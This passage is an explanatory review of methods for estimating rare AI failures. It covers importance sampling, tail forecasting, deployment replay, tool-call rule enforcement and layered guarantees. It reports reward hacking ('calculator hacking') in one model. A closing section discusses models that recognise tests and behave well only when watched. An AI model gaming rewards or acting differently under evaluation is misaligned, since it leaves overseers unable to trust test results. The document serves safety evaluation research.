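Wu and Hilton tested their estimation methods on a much simpler kind of failure, in which a small model ranks a particular target token as the most likely to come next. They drew prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, and chose target tokens that ranked first with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion prompts, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

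Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for prompts that favour the target token. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, does not need to find a failing prompt:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the network's internal activity just before the output.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records.
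4. Count the share of these that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 runs, this can give up to 4.3 billion artificial records. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation does not guarantee.

Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but searching for prompts cannot work in some cases. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Finding a prompt that produces a chosen hash would be practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

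Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no suitable prompt and estimated zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice. The decomposition method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method, a form of splitting applied to the network's internal activity, was less biased but made some large underestimates. The decomposition method did better than theirs when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, as a safety assessment might.

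Angell and colleagues studied a more realistic failure, a harmful response to a fixed request. They took 313 harmful requests and drew 10,000 responses to each from five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most likely response, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. They also estimated the probability of a harmful response by altering the model's internal activity to make such responses more likely, then reweighting the results. These estimates matched those from the 10,000 responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison could not check the method's smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion, because 10,000 responses are too few to reliably estimate probabilities below one in 10,000.

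*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, September 2026) reported probability estimates for events as rare as one in a billion, checked against independent reference probabilities. The method retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. For probabilities below one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling on the events that were easiest to verify, which concerned the presence of certain tokens. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, about 95% of estimates for these rarest events were within a factor of 16 of the reference value. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

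Both methods require the model's weights, and both give a probability for only one prompt. That probability is a poor guide to general use, because harmless rewording of the prompt can change it enormously. Angell and colleagues report a case in which the worst of 25 rewordings raised a model's estimated chance of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%.

Other researchers let the prompt vary, but only in ways they could describe exactly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used maths problems in which only certain names and numbers change. Failures clustered around particular values, and for one model and problem, 82% of them involved the fraction 2/7. Concentrating on such values took up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, converted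 random numbers into strings of tokens, which let them test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to the weights. They caution that the resulting probabilities are for comparing models and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developers tested. Their method works as follows:

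1. Draw test prompts from the expected use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the response shows the failure.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is.
5. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. About one prompt in 100 is at least as bad as the tenth, and about one in 1,000 is as bad as the worst. A tenfold increase in rarity therefore divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for the worst of 100,000. The predicted elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is thus about 1.7%, although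 no test prompt had one above 0.01%.

The straight line follows from assuming that the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of three standard patterns for extreme values. The assumption can be wrong if a few prompts differ in kind from the rest. If one prompt in 10,000 always causes the failure, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The forecast would still be 1.7%, but about ten of the 100,000 prompts would cause the failure every time.

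The researchers tested the method with 100 to 1,000 test prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Forecasts of the worst elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways to express the same information. The forecasts also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in deployment means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

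Angell and colleagues later made estimates for any harmful response instead of the specific sentence. Their estimates predicted the worst cases among unseen prompts well, but there were only 2.3 times as many unseen prompts as test prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that has already deployed a model can take test prompts from that model's conversation records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut off real conversations after a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and used a judge model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same judge to the new model's real conversations.

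The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error for that model was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended). The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. The main cause was that the replay did not fully reproduce the real environment. With an accurate environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

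Such errors matter most for agents, whose behaviour depends on what their tools return. The main tests excluded OpenAI's coding product and business customers, although the researchers report promising results from simulating tools. They set a detection threshold of about one in 33,000 responses, so the method is not designed to detect failures as rare as one in a million.

OpenAI now uses these simulations in its pre-release safety reviews. Outside evaluators generally cannot use them because, as OpenAI acknowledges, user conversations are private. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of conversations gave weaker but still useful predictions.

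### What rules on tool calls can guarantee

Engineers cannot yet prove much about what a large language model will write, but they can control what its tool calls do. A program outside the model checks each call before it runs, as a shield does with a robot's actions. Suppose a shop's agent may issue a refund only after an identity check. The program records completed checks and blocks any refund without one, so no unverified refund can occur, whatever the model writes. The proof assumes that the identity check works and that no refund can bypass the program, but it assumes nothing about the model, so it still holds after the model is retrained.

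Permissions are simpler still, because an agent cannot delete files if its account lacks permission to do so. Rules on data flow take more work. The program can label confidential files and block any message with that label from leaving the company. But a model's text may depend on anything it has read, so once the agent opens a confidential file, the program has to treat everything the agent writes afterward as confidential. This keeps the guarantee but blocks many harmless messages.

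*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several such systems, including Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into logic and uses an automatic solver to enforce them as the model generates its output. The paper reports that Agent-C broke none of the written rules on retail and airline benchmarks, but an agent can follow every rule and still do harm.

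| Harm a rule can prevent | Related harm it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Refunding a customer without an identity check | Talking a customer out of a refund they are owed |
| Emailing an outside address | Sending a colleague a misleading summary |
| Changing files outside the project | Writing code with a subtle fault inside it |
| Spending more than a set limit | Buying something unsuitable within the limit |

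The harms on the right depend on what the text means and what the user wanted. Developers can screen for them with a judge model, but the screening is only as reliable as the judge. Rules also do not reduce the number of random tests needed to bound the remaining harms. Proving part of the operating conditions safe would reduce that number, but rules exclude kinds of failure rather than kinds of situation, and a misleading summary could occur in almost any episode.

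### A proposal for layered guarantees

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover an agent's safety, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They propose three layers and illustrate them with a care robot that must visit several rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules, and would reject a visit during rest hours. The second checks whether the robot is certified for current conditions, and would block entry to a room closed for a clinical procedure. The third controls the robot's motion, and would stop the robot when someone steps into the corridor. A software-only agent has less need of the third layer.

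The probability that the whole system is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of the three layers works, given that the earlier layers did. If each is 99%, the product is about 97%. To limit the system's failure probability to one in a million, each layer could fail only about once in three million runs. Showing this for one layer by random testing would take about nine million clean runs, three times as many as testing the whole system directly. Dividing the system into layers therefore helps only if engineers have better evidence than random testing for some layers, such as a proof for the motion controller. For the first layer, Bensalem and colleagues list as an open problem how to turn informal intent into something a program can verify.

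The paper's formula for the minimum probability of safety is also wrong. It adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together but doesn't subtract the chance of all three failing together. Suppose all three layers fail together in 10% of runs and never fail otherwise. The formula gives a minimum of 100%, but the true probability is 90%. The mistake matters most when the layers share a language model, because one fault can then make them all fail. The paper's simplest bound, which adds up the three failure probabilities, remains valid in that case.

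### Models that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues note that models sometimes infer they are being tested and behave differently. They found that this happened far less often with replayed conversations than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in real use.

How much this weakens a test depends on how many episodes the agent recognises as tests, and which ones. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 random tests, but recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 are evidence about situations it takes to be real, so the upper bound on its failure rate in those situations is 1% instead of 0.1%. That bound assumes the 300 are a fair sample. If dangerous situations are the easiest to recognise as tests, the 300 will be mostly harmless ones. If the agent recognises every test, the record gives no bound, as with the systems that change after approval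 in Singh's proof. Testers also cannot reliably count the recognised episodes, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophic output over a range of prompts wide enough to include anything the model might meet in deployment. This might reveal a model that behaves well only in tests, but it would require methods that work on far larger models and longer outputs than theirs do. A program that enforces a rule, such as blocking unverified refunds, does so whether or not the model recognises a test.
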